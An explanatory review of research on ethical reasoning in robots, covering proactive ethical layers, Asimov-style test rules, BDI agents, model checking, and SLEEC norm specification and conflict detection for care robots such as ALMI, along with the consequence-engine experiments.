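# Proactive, transparent and verifiable ethical reasoning in robots: requirements and approaches

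## What the three requirements mean

Researchers in machine ethics try to build ethical considerations into the decisions of robots and other automated systems. Their work on robots often uses one small laboratory case. A robot is crossing a floor with a hole in it, and a person is walking towards the same hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on or turn right. Going straight on would drop it into the hole, and turning right would probably make it collide with the person. An ordinary safe robot would therefore stand still or turn left, and the person would fall in. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, pointed out that a robot able to predict where the person is heading could collide with her on purpose to keep her out of the hole.

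Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, took up a version of this case with two humanoid robots, one of them standing in for the person. They asked what properties would make a robot's ethical reasoning more useful in the real world, and named three:

- It should be proactive. The robot can start an action itself where doing nothing risks breaking an ethical principle.
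- It should be transparent. People with a stake in the robot's behaviour can inspect its reasoning directly, and perhaps also get an explanation they can understand.
- It should be verifiable. Someone can check that the reasoning respects the values it is supposed to respect, particularly where safety is at stake.

Bremner and colleagues argue that the three requirements matter more when a robot reasons about ethics, because people will only accept such a robot if it respects their values and they can see that it does. If a robot bumps into someone on purpose, for example, there should be a way to show why. Bremner and colleagues accept that a machine could reason about ethics without meeting the requirements, and that transparency and verifiability would improve most software.

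### Two senses of "proactive"

The word covers two different abilities, and a robot can have either one alone.

One requirement is that the robot predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. It runs an internal simulation of itself, its surroundings and the people nearby to work out what each possible next action would lead to. Winfield's group called its version a consequence engine. In an early description on Robohub, a robotics website, the engine simulated about thirty possible next actions every half second and blocked the bad ones, while the rest of the software decided what to do. A robot built like that could foresee the person's fall and still let it happen if nothing in its software generated walking over to her as an option.

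The other ability is starting an action because inaction would allow harm. This doesn't strictly need a simulation. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a system that monitors conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles. It steps in with a remark or a gesture only when cues such as raised voices suggest trouble.

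Bremner and colleagues want both abilities, but they define the requirement as the second. Their robot uses prediction to find out when the requirement applies.

A robot that intervenes uninvited may interfere with a choice someone has made knowingly. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home, which might reasonably check that the owner knows the risks but should then let them smoke. So a proactive robot may first have to find out what the person wants, and how strongly. The hole case doesn't address this problem, because the robot's model assumes that the person doesn't know where the danger is.

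### Where an ethical layer sits

Most robot control software fits a scheme with three levels. The top level sets goals, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle level breaks each goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening the door. The bottom level turns each task into motor actions, such as driving forward or raising an arm.

An ethical layer is a fourth part, separate from these, that checks proposed tasks against ethical rules before the robot carries them out. The idea comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose group designed such a layer for autonomous weapons. It vetoed any use of lethal force that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. A layer that can only veto or filter what the rest of the robot proposes is called an ethical governor. A governor can't meet the proactive requirement on its own because it only checks the proposals it receives.

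One solution is for the ordinary controller to propose everything the robot could do. That worked in the 2014 experiment, where the researchers divided a small arena into grid squares and treated each square as an option, meaning one task the robot could carry out next. This approach seems unlikely to work in a kitchen. Engineers would also have to rewrite the controller, which undermines the main advantage of a separate layer, that they can check it independently of everything else. Bremner and colleagues instead let the ethical layer generate its own options, but only when every option from the controller looks ethically unsatisfactory.

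The paper's ethical layer sits between the task level and the action level. It takes in proposed tasks and passes the most ethically appropriate one down for execution. It works on tasks because they best suited the particular rules being tested, so another code of ethics might call for a different position. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, had proposed a layer that could check goals and motor actions as well. They also remark that human moral decisions most likely use the same mental machinery as other decisions. The layer is separate to help engineers and isn't meant as a theory of how morality works.

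### What kind of ethical agent this is

The term "ethical robot" can suggest much more than a program that compares places to walk to. The philosopher James Moor (2009) described the range in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. A digital watch is an "ethical impact agent" if it gets its owner to appointments on time. A cash machine that checks the balance before paying out is an "implicit ethical agent" because its designers built the ethics in. An "explicit ethical agent" processes ethical information itself, works out what to do in a variety of situations, and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A "full ethical agent", such as a normal adult human, does all that and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something).

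Moor recommended explicit agents as the goal for robot ethics, and Bremner and colleagues follow him. They argue only that a robot's reasoning should take ethical considerations into account, and explicitly do not claim that the robot must be a full moral agent.

Their robot is a modest example of an explicit agent. It holds its ethical rules in a form that people can read and compares options against them, but the ranking of the rules never changes and the only harm it accounts for is getting too close to a dangerous object. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and this robot is probably one such case. It is still unusual, since Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI applications, from autonomous vehicles to content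 filters, as implicit agents because their good behaviour comes from built-in safety constraints and involves no deliberation about values.

An explicit agent needs some standard for judging options. The standard can be an action's consequences, as in consequentialist ethics, or whether the action and the purpose behind it conform to a code of duties, as in deontological ethics. According to Vanderelst and Winfield, most earlier designs used logic to check a robot's behaviour against fixed ethical constraints. Arkin's weapons governor worked this way, and its prohibitions and obligations look more like duties than forecasts of outcomes. Winfield explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that his group chose a consequentialist approach because a simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to say how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. Bremner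 and colleagues add that judging purposes would require attributing the correct states of mind to a machine.

Simulation handles collisions well, but Dennis and Fisher note that it is not effective for establishing risks to a person's free will and is unlikely to be enough for privacy within a family. This may be part of why so many of these experiments involve collisions.

Builders also have to decide whether to write the rules in advance or have the robot learn what is acceptable. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), written rules suit limited domains where designers can predict the situations that will arise. The designers choose the ethical theory before the robot goes into use, and it doesn't change afterwards, so they can verify the system first. But they must give each general guideline one clear interpretation and find a way to turn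 continuous sensor readings into statements that are either true or false.

A learning system starts from examples. It might receive a reward each time it picks the more moral of two actions. Bremner and colleagues chose written rules because people can inspect and verify them more easily, though they grant that a learning system can still be transparent. GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson, derives a principle from ethicists' judgements about particular cases and can then use that principle to explain a decision.

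The trade-off remains. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still describes symbolic methods, which include written rules, as often more transparent and simpler to verify, and machine learning as typically easier to scale. Researchers are still trying to combine the two. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) builds on the consequence-engine work and identifies a gap, the lack of a unified real-time mechanism that joins learned perception to symbolic reasoning.

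### Asimov's laws as a test code

Someone has to supply the rules, and no agreed code of robot ethics exists even for simple scenarios. Bremner and colleagues borrowed theirs from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose three laws of robotics run roughly as follows:

1. A robot must not injure a human, or let a human come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the first law.
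3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

The proactive requirement comes from the second half of the first law. A robot that only avoids hurting people satisfies the first half, but it can still stand by while someone falls into a hole.

The laws are poor as a serious code of ethics, as Bremner and colleagues acknowledge. If two people are in danger and the robot can save only one, the first law forbids both choices and offers no way to pick. Moor argues that, taken literally, the first law might also oblige a robot to roam the world preventing harm, or to interfere with most of its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk. But the laws make a good test case because they are short, well known and already deal with robots and humans, whereas a general theory such as utilitarianism would need adapting first. Bremner and colleagues use them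 only to demonstrate the design.

The robot applies the laws by looking at predicted outcomes, although the laws read like a list of duties. For each option, it estimates how close the person would end up to the danger, how far the robot would end up from the place it was told to go, and how close the robot would come to the danger.

### BDI agents and model checking

Two pieces of computer science carry most of the weight for transparency and verifiability.

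A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent is a program that makes decisions by applying rules to explicit data of these three kinds. Beliefs are statements the program currently stores about its surroundings, and they may be false. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, removes any goals it has achieved, finds a rule whose condition holds, and carries out that rule.

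Suppose the 2019 robot's controller proposes walking to point A or point B, and the simulation predicts that the person will end up too close to danger either way. The agent then adds a belief that it needs proactive options. One of its rules has this belief as its condition, and carrying out the rule triggers the planner, which suggests points where the robot could intercept the person. Anyone reading the log afterwards can follow the belief, the rule and the result in order. Bremner and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to extract such an explanation from artificial neural networks.

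Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a model of a system to see whether a property, a precise requirement usually written in logic, always holds. For example, a robot might have two options, each of which leaves a person either safe or in danger, giving four cases. The property could be that the robot never picks a dangerous option when the other is safe. The model checker runs the robot's rules on all four cases. If a programming error makes the robot always take the first option, the checker will find the case where the first option is dangerous and the second is safe, and report it as a counterexample. A person could check four cases by hand, but with a handful of options and several ranked rules, the number of cases grows so quickly that ordinary testing will miss some.

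The search covers the robot's decisions but not the world they are about. Bremner and colleagues concede that the real world is too unpredictable for anyone to prove that a robot will act rightly every time. A proof can still establish that the robot chose "for the right reasons", given what it believed. If the sensors miss the hole in the floor, a fully verified robot will reason correctly from the false belief that there is no hole.

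### Why hold robots to this standard

The argument for these requirements starts with safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls. Engineers already expect these systems to meet high standards of validation, preferably with formal verification, which is a proof that the system meets its specification. Safety is itself an ethical principle, so some of a robot's ethical reasoning already falls under those standards. Bremner and colleagues extend the argument to ethical principles in general, because these are fundamental to how a society judges itself and others. They call a system "ethically critical" if it could damage any value that its community considers important, and argue that such systems should in general meet the same high standards.

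This is hard to object to for physical safety, but extending it to every important value is a much bigger step. A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera could damage its owner's privacy, which would make it ethically critical, but it isn't obvious that it should be treated like an autopilot. It is also unclear what one would verify, because a property that captures dignity is harder to define than a collision. Even a proof that the robot obeys a stated rule about dignity would not show that the rule is good.

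Still, the thought behind it has some merit. Dennis and Fisher observe that people tolerate a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to tolerate a system that violates their privacy and can't explain why. Charisi and colleagues add that a person can have their own motives for behaving well, while a machine's motivation has to come from designers, users and regulators. Each of those groups needs some assurance that the machine does what they wanted. Farrell and colleagues say that how to provide this assurance is unresolved for autonomous systems generally.

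### From 2014 to 2019

The 2019 design built on five years of work in Bristol and Liverpool. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built the first version on small wheeled robots called e-pucks and showed that one robot could put itself at risk to keep another from harm. Winfield called the result "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, then rebuilt the decision step as a small agent program so that a model checker could examine it. Vanderelst and Winfield moved to humanoid NAO robots with a separate ethical layer and added obedience to spoken orders, but their layer reduced the predicted outcomes to a single score, which made its decisions harder to understand and verify. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher reported that the Bristol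 researchers were working on a layer that could request new options itself, and said that this would be the first concrete implementation of ethical proactivity in such systems. Bremner and colleagues finished that layer and replaced the single score with ranked rules, where a lower rule counts only when the higher ones don't separate the options. They also added a recorder called an ethical black box and ran a model checker on the part that makes the choice. They describe the outcome as "what is believed to be the first formally verified ethical robot", though a footnote limits the demonstration to a simple laboratory test scenario.

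## Writing the rules and checking them for conflicts

The Bristol robot followed three laws, based on Asimov's, in a fixed ranking. A care robot in someone's home needs dozens of rules. The people who know most about what those rules should be, such as nurses, lawyers and the person who will live with the robot, usually don't write software. They also tend to start from principles that are too general to act on. For example, a robot instructed to respect autonomy still can't decide whether to phone for help when a man lying on the kitchen floor tells it not to.

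A group of researchers centred on the University of York has worked on this step for several years. They write norms as SLEEC rules, which have the form "when X then Y unless Z" and express a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, lay out the whole process in five stages:

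1. The team lists the robot's capabilities, meaning what it can sense and what it can do.
2. Stakeholders turn general principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Software searches the rules for conflicts and other logical defects.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot's training data and into guardrails, which block forbidden actions while the robot runs.
5. A verification tool checks a model of the robot's design against the rules before anyone deploys it.

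A failure at any stage sends the team back to an earlier one. If they can't fix the problem there either, the project stops.

The running example is ALMI, a prototype that puts AI software on a wheeled robot with an arm. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and calls for help if the person falls or a fire breaks out. The developers chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

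### From a principle to a rule

Capabilities come first because they determine which norms matter. A camera lets the robot notice a fall, but it also films someone at home, so privacy becomes an issue. Norms can also require new capabilities. If the robot can tell that someone is unwell, a duty of care means it should also have a way to get help.

The team writes each capability as an event or a measure. An event happens at an instant, like HumanOnFloor or CallEmergencySupport. A measure is a value the robot can look up at any time, like userOccupied. Besides measures for cooking and detecting falls, ALMI has one called humanAssents, which the researchers added because the ethical frameworks they consulted suggested that the robot should check whether a fallen person agrees to the emergency call.

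The stakeholders then choose a concrete proxy for each principle. For autonomy they chose assent, which the robot can establish through speech recognition. "Respect autonomy" becomes the rule that the robot must not call emergency support for a set number of minutes if the person on the floor doesn't assent. This rule is much narrower than the principle, and the choice of proxy later causes one of the faults in ALMI's rules.

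*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method for this stage. Its discussion of dignity in adult care shows that one principle can produce many different rules. A robot might address a user as "Professor" or "Rabbi", let her make her own tea if she prefers, and help her put on religious vestments. Townsend and colleagues argue that deriving such rules takes judgement and can't be done mechanically, and that people may want to revise the principle itself once they see what it implies in a real case.

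### The rule language

The York researchers developed the syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, illustrate it with a firefighting drone. If a person is nearby when the drone's camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm within two seconds; otherwise it must fly home. The word "within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the drone misses it. A rule can also forbid an event, but only for a stated time, because an open-ended ban would disable it permanently.

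The "unless" part is called a defeater, and a rule can have several. Another of the drone's rules requires the alarm whenever the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case the drone should fly home to spare them the noise. A second defeater cancels the instruction to fly home if the air is hotter than 35 °C, because such heat suggests a nearby fire, which outweighs a bystander's objection to being filmed. When several defeaters apply, the last one in the chain takes precedence.

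Suppose a rule requires a care robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. The "unless" clause is a defeater, and a defeater with no response of its own only lifts the duty to open the curtains. A robot that opens them while the user is undressed doesn't break the rule, though people who aren't used to logic may read it as protecting privacy. To protect the user, the rule's writers have to add that the robot must *not* open the curtains, and for how long.

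### Four kinds of defect

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define exactly what can go wrong in a ruleset. Their definitions use traces, which are timed records of events and measures. L(R) is the set of all traces that obey every rule in a ruleset R.

- A rule is redundant if deleting it permits no new traces. Suppose one rule requires the robot to signal as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtains, and another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that allows 30 minutes from the request adds nothing. If the second rule allowed 40 minutes, the third would matter again.
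- Two or more rules conflict if the robot can reach a point where it can't obey them all. In a vacuous conflict this happens every time a certain rule applies, as when one rule requires the curtains open within 30 minutes and another forbids opening them for 40. A situational conflict arises only in particular circumstances, so it is harder to spot.
- A ruleset is over-restrictive if it rules out something the robot is for. If p is the desired behaviour, then L(R) ∩ L(p) is empty. For example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It will be gone after 25 minutes at most, so it can never keep the user company for half an hour.
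- A ruleset is insufficient if a robot can obey all of it and still do something its authors wanted to prevent. If c is the unwanted behaviour, L(R) ∩ L(c) is not empty. The curtain rule with the bare "unless" is insufficient in this way.

Software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. For the other two defects, people must first write down the robot's purpose and their concerns. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before looking for these two defects, because conflicting rules define inconsistent behaviour and could distort the results.

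### Checking pairs or checking the whole set

Two tools carry out these checks. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation for timed processes, and a model checker then checks each pair of rules for conflicts and redundancies. LEGOS-SLEEC, which covers all four defects, translates the whole ruleset into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether any trace satisfies all the rules at once.

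Comparing the rules in pairs would miss the redundant curtain rule above, because it is redundant only given the other two rules together.

Pairwise checking is still useful. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because the same translation can later be used to check the robot's design against the rules, which first-order logic doesn't support as directly. However, *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people without technical training find the model checker's counterexamples difficult to interpret, and uses a language model to explain them. LEGOS-SLEEC highlights the responsible clauses in the rules themselves, but it detects situational conflicts only where one rule directly blocks another's response, so it misses the class that Feng and colleagues call transitive. Calinescu and colleagues treat the two tools as complementary.

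Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and a system that monitors drivers' attention. The teams had already reviewed their rules by hand, but the tool still found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 genuine gaps. It checked each project in less than a minute on a laptop. The conflicts would have been hard to find by reading, because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of 20 to 33. ALMI's 39 rules contained three conflicts and one gap.

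The study had no control group, and the people who wrote and judged these rules were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from those who built the tool. The study is therefore good evidence that careful people write defective rules and that software can find the defects, but weaker evidence that outsiders could use the tool. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, gave an improved version to a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved problems faster than with the old version. For gaps in the rules, the new version listed existing rules that might be relevant, which helped when it listed three but much less when it listed nine.

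### The fallen user and the smoke alarm

Two of ALMI's rules look sensible when read separately. R2, which covers fires, is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". R3, which covers falls, is "when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes", with the defeater "unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes".

Now suppose the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later.

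| Minute | What happens | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and refuses assent | Doesn't apply yet | Forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still forbids a call |
| 3 | R2's deadline arrives | The robot breaks R2 if it hasn't called | The robot breaks R3 if it calls |
| 4 | The ban ends | Too late | Allows a call again |

No robot can obey both rules in this case. In general, if the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall and the ban lasts *B* minutes, the rules conflict whenever *a* + 2 ≤ *B*. With a four-minute ban, they conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall.

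Calinescu and colleagues are a little careless with the numbers. They say the conflict arises when the alarm comes within three minutes of the fall. But if it came after two and a half minutes, the robot could wait for the ban to end, call immediately and satisfy both rules. They also propose cutting the ban "from 3 minutes to 1 minute", but their table of rules gives it as four. A three-minute ban would still conflict with R2, but only for alarms in the first minute. An engineer would need to know which number the stakeholders had agreed on.

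R3 has another fault, which arises even without a fire. People who are unconscious after a fall are in the most danger, but they can't assent, so humanAssents is false and the defeater forbids the call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never summon help for an unresponsive person on the floor. Under a literal reading of the rule, the ban expires after four minutes, so a call at minute five would be allowed but not required. However, if the fall detector kept reporting a person on the floor, each report would restart the ban.

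The cause is the proxy measure humanAssents, which is false both when someone says no and when they say nothing, even though only saying no is an exercise of autonomy.

The revised rule, R3', keeps the basic form but changes the defeater to "unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute". An unconscious person no longer triggers the defeater, so the robot must call within four minutes. If a conscious person refuses and the smoke alarm then sounds, the one-minute ban always ends before R2's two-minute deadline, as would any ban shorter than two minutes.

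This repairs both faults as Calinescu and colleagues describe them, but a user who is wide awake and says no is now protected for only one minute. After that, the rules neither require nor forbid a call. Some stakeholders would presumably prefer a longer ban with an exception for fire.

The rules can also still conflict, depending on the order of events. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, which gives the robot two minutes to call. A minute and a half later, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help. R2 requires a call by minute 2, but R3' forbids one until minute 2.5. This is a situational conflict under the definition that Feng and colleagues use. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this case, but R2 doesn't require it to call that soon.

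To follow R3', the robot must also be able to tell whether someone is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained model to detect a reaction. Checking the rules can't reveal mistakes in this step. A deaf user might not answer, and the robot would then call an ambulance she didn't want. Or the model might mistake a groan for a response, and the ban would then apply to someone who is barely conscious.

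### How a repaired fault can come back

In the implementation stage, engineers turn the rules into guardrails that monitor the robot's perceptions and decisions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach that enforces SLEEC rules while the system runs. Because guardrails are separate from the rest of the robot's software, engineers can update them without retraining the robot.

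Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for R3' as preventing the emergency call unless the user assents or something with higher priority applies, such as a smoke alarm. This description omits the condition that the user be responsive and the one-minute limit. A guardrail built exactly as described would bring back the fault that the previous stage had removed, because the robot would block the call for an unconscious person who had not assented. The description also gives the smoke alarm a priority that neither R2 nor R3' contains. That priority is probably a good idea, but it should be in the rules, where the tools can check it.

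This is most likely a loose summary in a paper, not a bug in a working robot. It is still a natural mistake, since most people would remember the rule as "don't call without assent". Verifying the design against R3' should catch it. Verifying against the old R3, which Calinescu and colleagues name in their verification example, would not. A robot that leaves the unconscious person on the floor obeys the old R3.

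### Learning the rules from ethicists' judgements

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state a rule. GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) relies on this by deriving principles from judgements about cases. In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. For each case, an ethicist names the relevant features, scores both actions on each feature, and says which action is better.

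In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control and leaving the driver alone score the same on avoiding collisions and on staying in lane. Leaving the driver alone scores two points higher on respect for autonomy, and the ethicist prefers it. In another case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason. Taking control scores two points higher on staying in lane and two points lower on respect for autonomy, and the ethicist prefers it.

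GenEth starts with a principle so general that it allows every preference, including the wrong ones. It then narrows the principle step by step until it fits all the ethicist's verdicts and none of their opposites. After these two cases, the principle ranks an action above the alternative if it is at least one point better on lane-keeping, or no more than one point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth reports a contradiction, which means either that one verdict is wrong or that the ethicist has left out a feature that distinguishes the cases.

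Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles from four domains by comparing its answers with those of five ethicists, and 123 of the ethicists' 140 answers (88%) matched. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because about 60% of the questions came from cases GenEth had learned from, and one ethicist worked on the project and agreed every time. Without him the figure is about 85%. Still, for every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system. Dennis and Fisher report that the Andersons later connected GenEth to a simulated NAO robot, which used a learned principle to choose among six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medication.

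Learned principles are attractive because each clause can be traced to the cases behind it, which serve as precedents for the robot's choice. But they can have the same defects as written ones. The driving principle that GenEth derived from six cases has one clause that makes an action preferable if it is better at staying in lane, and another that makes an action preferable if it is better at preventing imminent harm to people. If a car can only avoid a pedestrian by leaving its lane, staying is preferable under the first clause and swerving is preferable under the second, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover every situation a driving system might face, and expect more cases to refine the principle. A conflict check like the ones for SLEEC rules would show which cases to add.

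### Rules about matters of degree

A SLEEC condition is either met or not met. Even a numerical measure such as temperature is only checked against a threshold, but being "undressed" or "highly distressed" is a matter of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

The example is again the robot at the curtains, which should open them if the user is dressed. If she isn't, it should keep them closed, unless she is highly distressed and wants them open. The user decides how much each kind of clothing counts. A top might be worth 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a dress 1, and she might set the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so she is dressed. A hat and one sock add up to 0.23, so she isn't.

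Distress takes more work. The robot reads the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how well each reading fits labels such as "low" or "high". Each combination of labels has a rule that assigns a distress level: 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. There are 81 combinations and three possible levels for each, which gives the 243 possible rules that Assadi and Inverardi count. A rule's weight *w* is the fit of its worst-fitting reading, and the robot takes the weighted average of the levels *D*:

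distress = Σ *wD* / Σ *w*

In their example the result is 0.635. The threshold is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

Letting users define "dressed" is an improvement, since its meaning differs between people and cultures. The distress score is harder to defend. A raised heart rate could come from exercise rather than distress. The score also still has a sharp cutoff, which is now harder for the user to see. At 0.61 the user's wish outweighs her privacy, but at 0.59 it doesn't. Assadi and Inverardi work through the method on paper and report no trial with users.

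Assadi and Inverardi also object to the word "unless". Earlier formalisations, including *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), treat it as a kind of "or". They argue that this produces inconsistencies when a rule has several defeaters, and use a chain of "if, then, else" instead. The stakeholders who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues strongly preferred "unless", mainly because they found rules with several defeaters easier to read that way. Software could presumably translate "unless" into "if, then, else", so there seems little reason to make lawyers write the chains themselves.

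### When stakeholders disagree

Logical tools can show that two rules conflict, but someone has to decide which should give way. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict in which one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the message. The conflict reflects a disagreement over whether to prioritize preventing harm or the user's autonomy and privacy. For example, a worried daughter might want every fall reported even if her father does not.

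Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and they think agreement is likely to emerge in many of the areas where people will use autonomous systems. Their results give this some support, since the most contested domain was whether a care worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, which they regard as an unlikely job for a machine. But a robot at home can't always avoid contested decisions, because when the father is on the floor, it takes a side whether or not it calls.

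In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) have people resolve conflicts between a robot's rules in advance. In their example, a care robot's duty to respect the user's wishes conflicts with its duty to prevent harm when the user needs medication, and the right course depends partly on how urgent the medicine is. The stakeholders decide what the robot should do in each situation, the developers write these decisions as defeaters, and the robot only carries them out. To make the choices fairer, Townsend and colleagues ask the stakeholders to imagine being behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", not knowing which person in the situation they will be. They cite experiments in which people behind such a veil were more likely to favour the worst off, but they do not claim that the stakeholders' choices are morally correct.

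In the 2022 paper, Townsend and colleagues argue that a fair dialogue gives the rules legitimacy. They also acknowledge that talking longer may uncover deeper disagreement, and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts.

If legitimacy comes from the dialogue, it matters a great deal who takes part. The ALMI developers consulted potential users about the robot's tasks. But the stakeholders who wrote and debugged the 233 rules in the study by Feng and colleagues were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. None of them took part as a patient or a care-home resident. GenEth consults only ethicists. Experts may be better at noticing conflicts, but it is hard to see why they, rather than the person refusing, should decide how long a refusal counts.

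### Knowing when the rules are complete

No tool can certify that a ruleset covers everything, because the check for insufficiency only tests the concerns that people thought to write down. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They list when a ruleset is "sufficient" as an open problem and call for formal stopping criteria.

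The nine case studies suggest that complete rule sets are a long way off. All nine had gaps, including those for systems already in use. About 60% of the repairs added a rule, and each new rule can conflict with the old ones, so the checks have to start again. The stakeholders also didn't always agree on what counted as a gap. For instance, they debated whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. They dismissed six of the concerns they had raised, mostly because they had worded them too generally.

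Sometimes the process won't converge. The stakeholders may not agree, the robot may need an ability nobody can build or afford, or it may lose so many capabilities for ethical reasons that it is no longer useful. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project in such cases as a positive outcome, because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms from being deployed. Cancelling may also identify gaps for regulators and engineers to work on.

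They are right that a process which can never end in "no" isn't much of a check. If nobody can make ALMI distinguish an unconscious person from one who is refusing help, it shouldn't be deciding whether to call an ambulance. But cancelling the project can also harm people, because someone who lives alone and falls may then have neither a robot nor a person to make the call. And if any disagreement is enough to stop a project, the most stubborn stakeholder has a veto. The process also doesn't assign the decision to cancel to anyone, and the company that has paid for the robot has a strong incentive to keep looking for another defeater.

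## Predicting outcomes and finding better options

A rule against letting people come to harm is only useful if the robot can tell that harm is coming. The Bristol robots use internal simulation to predict it. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), Winfield links this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test".

### The consequence engine

The consequence engine that Winfield, Blum and Liu built in 2014 starts from the current position and heading of the robot and the person. For each action the robot could take next, it simulates the robot taking that action while the person keeps walking, and then scores the outcome for both of them. The paper illustrates the scoring with the hole in the floor, where 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall:

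| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |

Standing still is one of the simulated actions, so harm through inaction gets a score like any other harm.

The e-puck experiment used an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. The researchers programmed the hole's position into the first robot's simulation. A second e-puck, which couldn't sense the hole, represented the person. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed and restarted every half second, which gave it 300 seconds of simulated time per cycle. It simulated each action 10 seconds ahead, so it could test about 30 actions per cycle.

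The working robots scored each possible destination higher the closer it was to the robot's goal, instead of using scores of 0, 4 and 10. When the simulation showed the other robot in danger, a second, stronger term raised the scores of destinations towards that robot.

With one "human", the robot diverted it from the hole in every run, though the paper doesn't say how many runs there were. The robot didn't need a real collision to do this, because the "human" was a second e-puck with its own infra-red obstacle avoidance and turned away when the robot came close. The rescue therefore relied on the "human" reacting predictably to an obstacle.

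### Two people in danger at once

The team then added a second "human", and both headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The 14 failures are odd because the robot had enough time to save one "human". Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) explains that, in the videos, the robot set off towards one "human", turned almost immediately towards the other, and ended up too late for either. The engine keeps no memory from one cycle to the next, so it doesn't favour finishing a rescue that the robot has begun. Many of the successes came from noise, because small differences in starting position and timing meant that one "human" sometimes registered as in danger slightly before the other.

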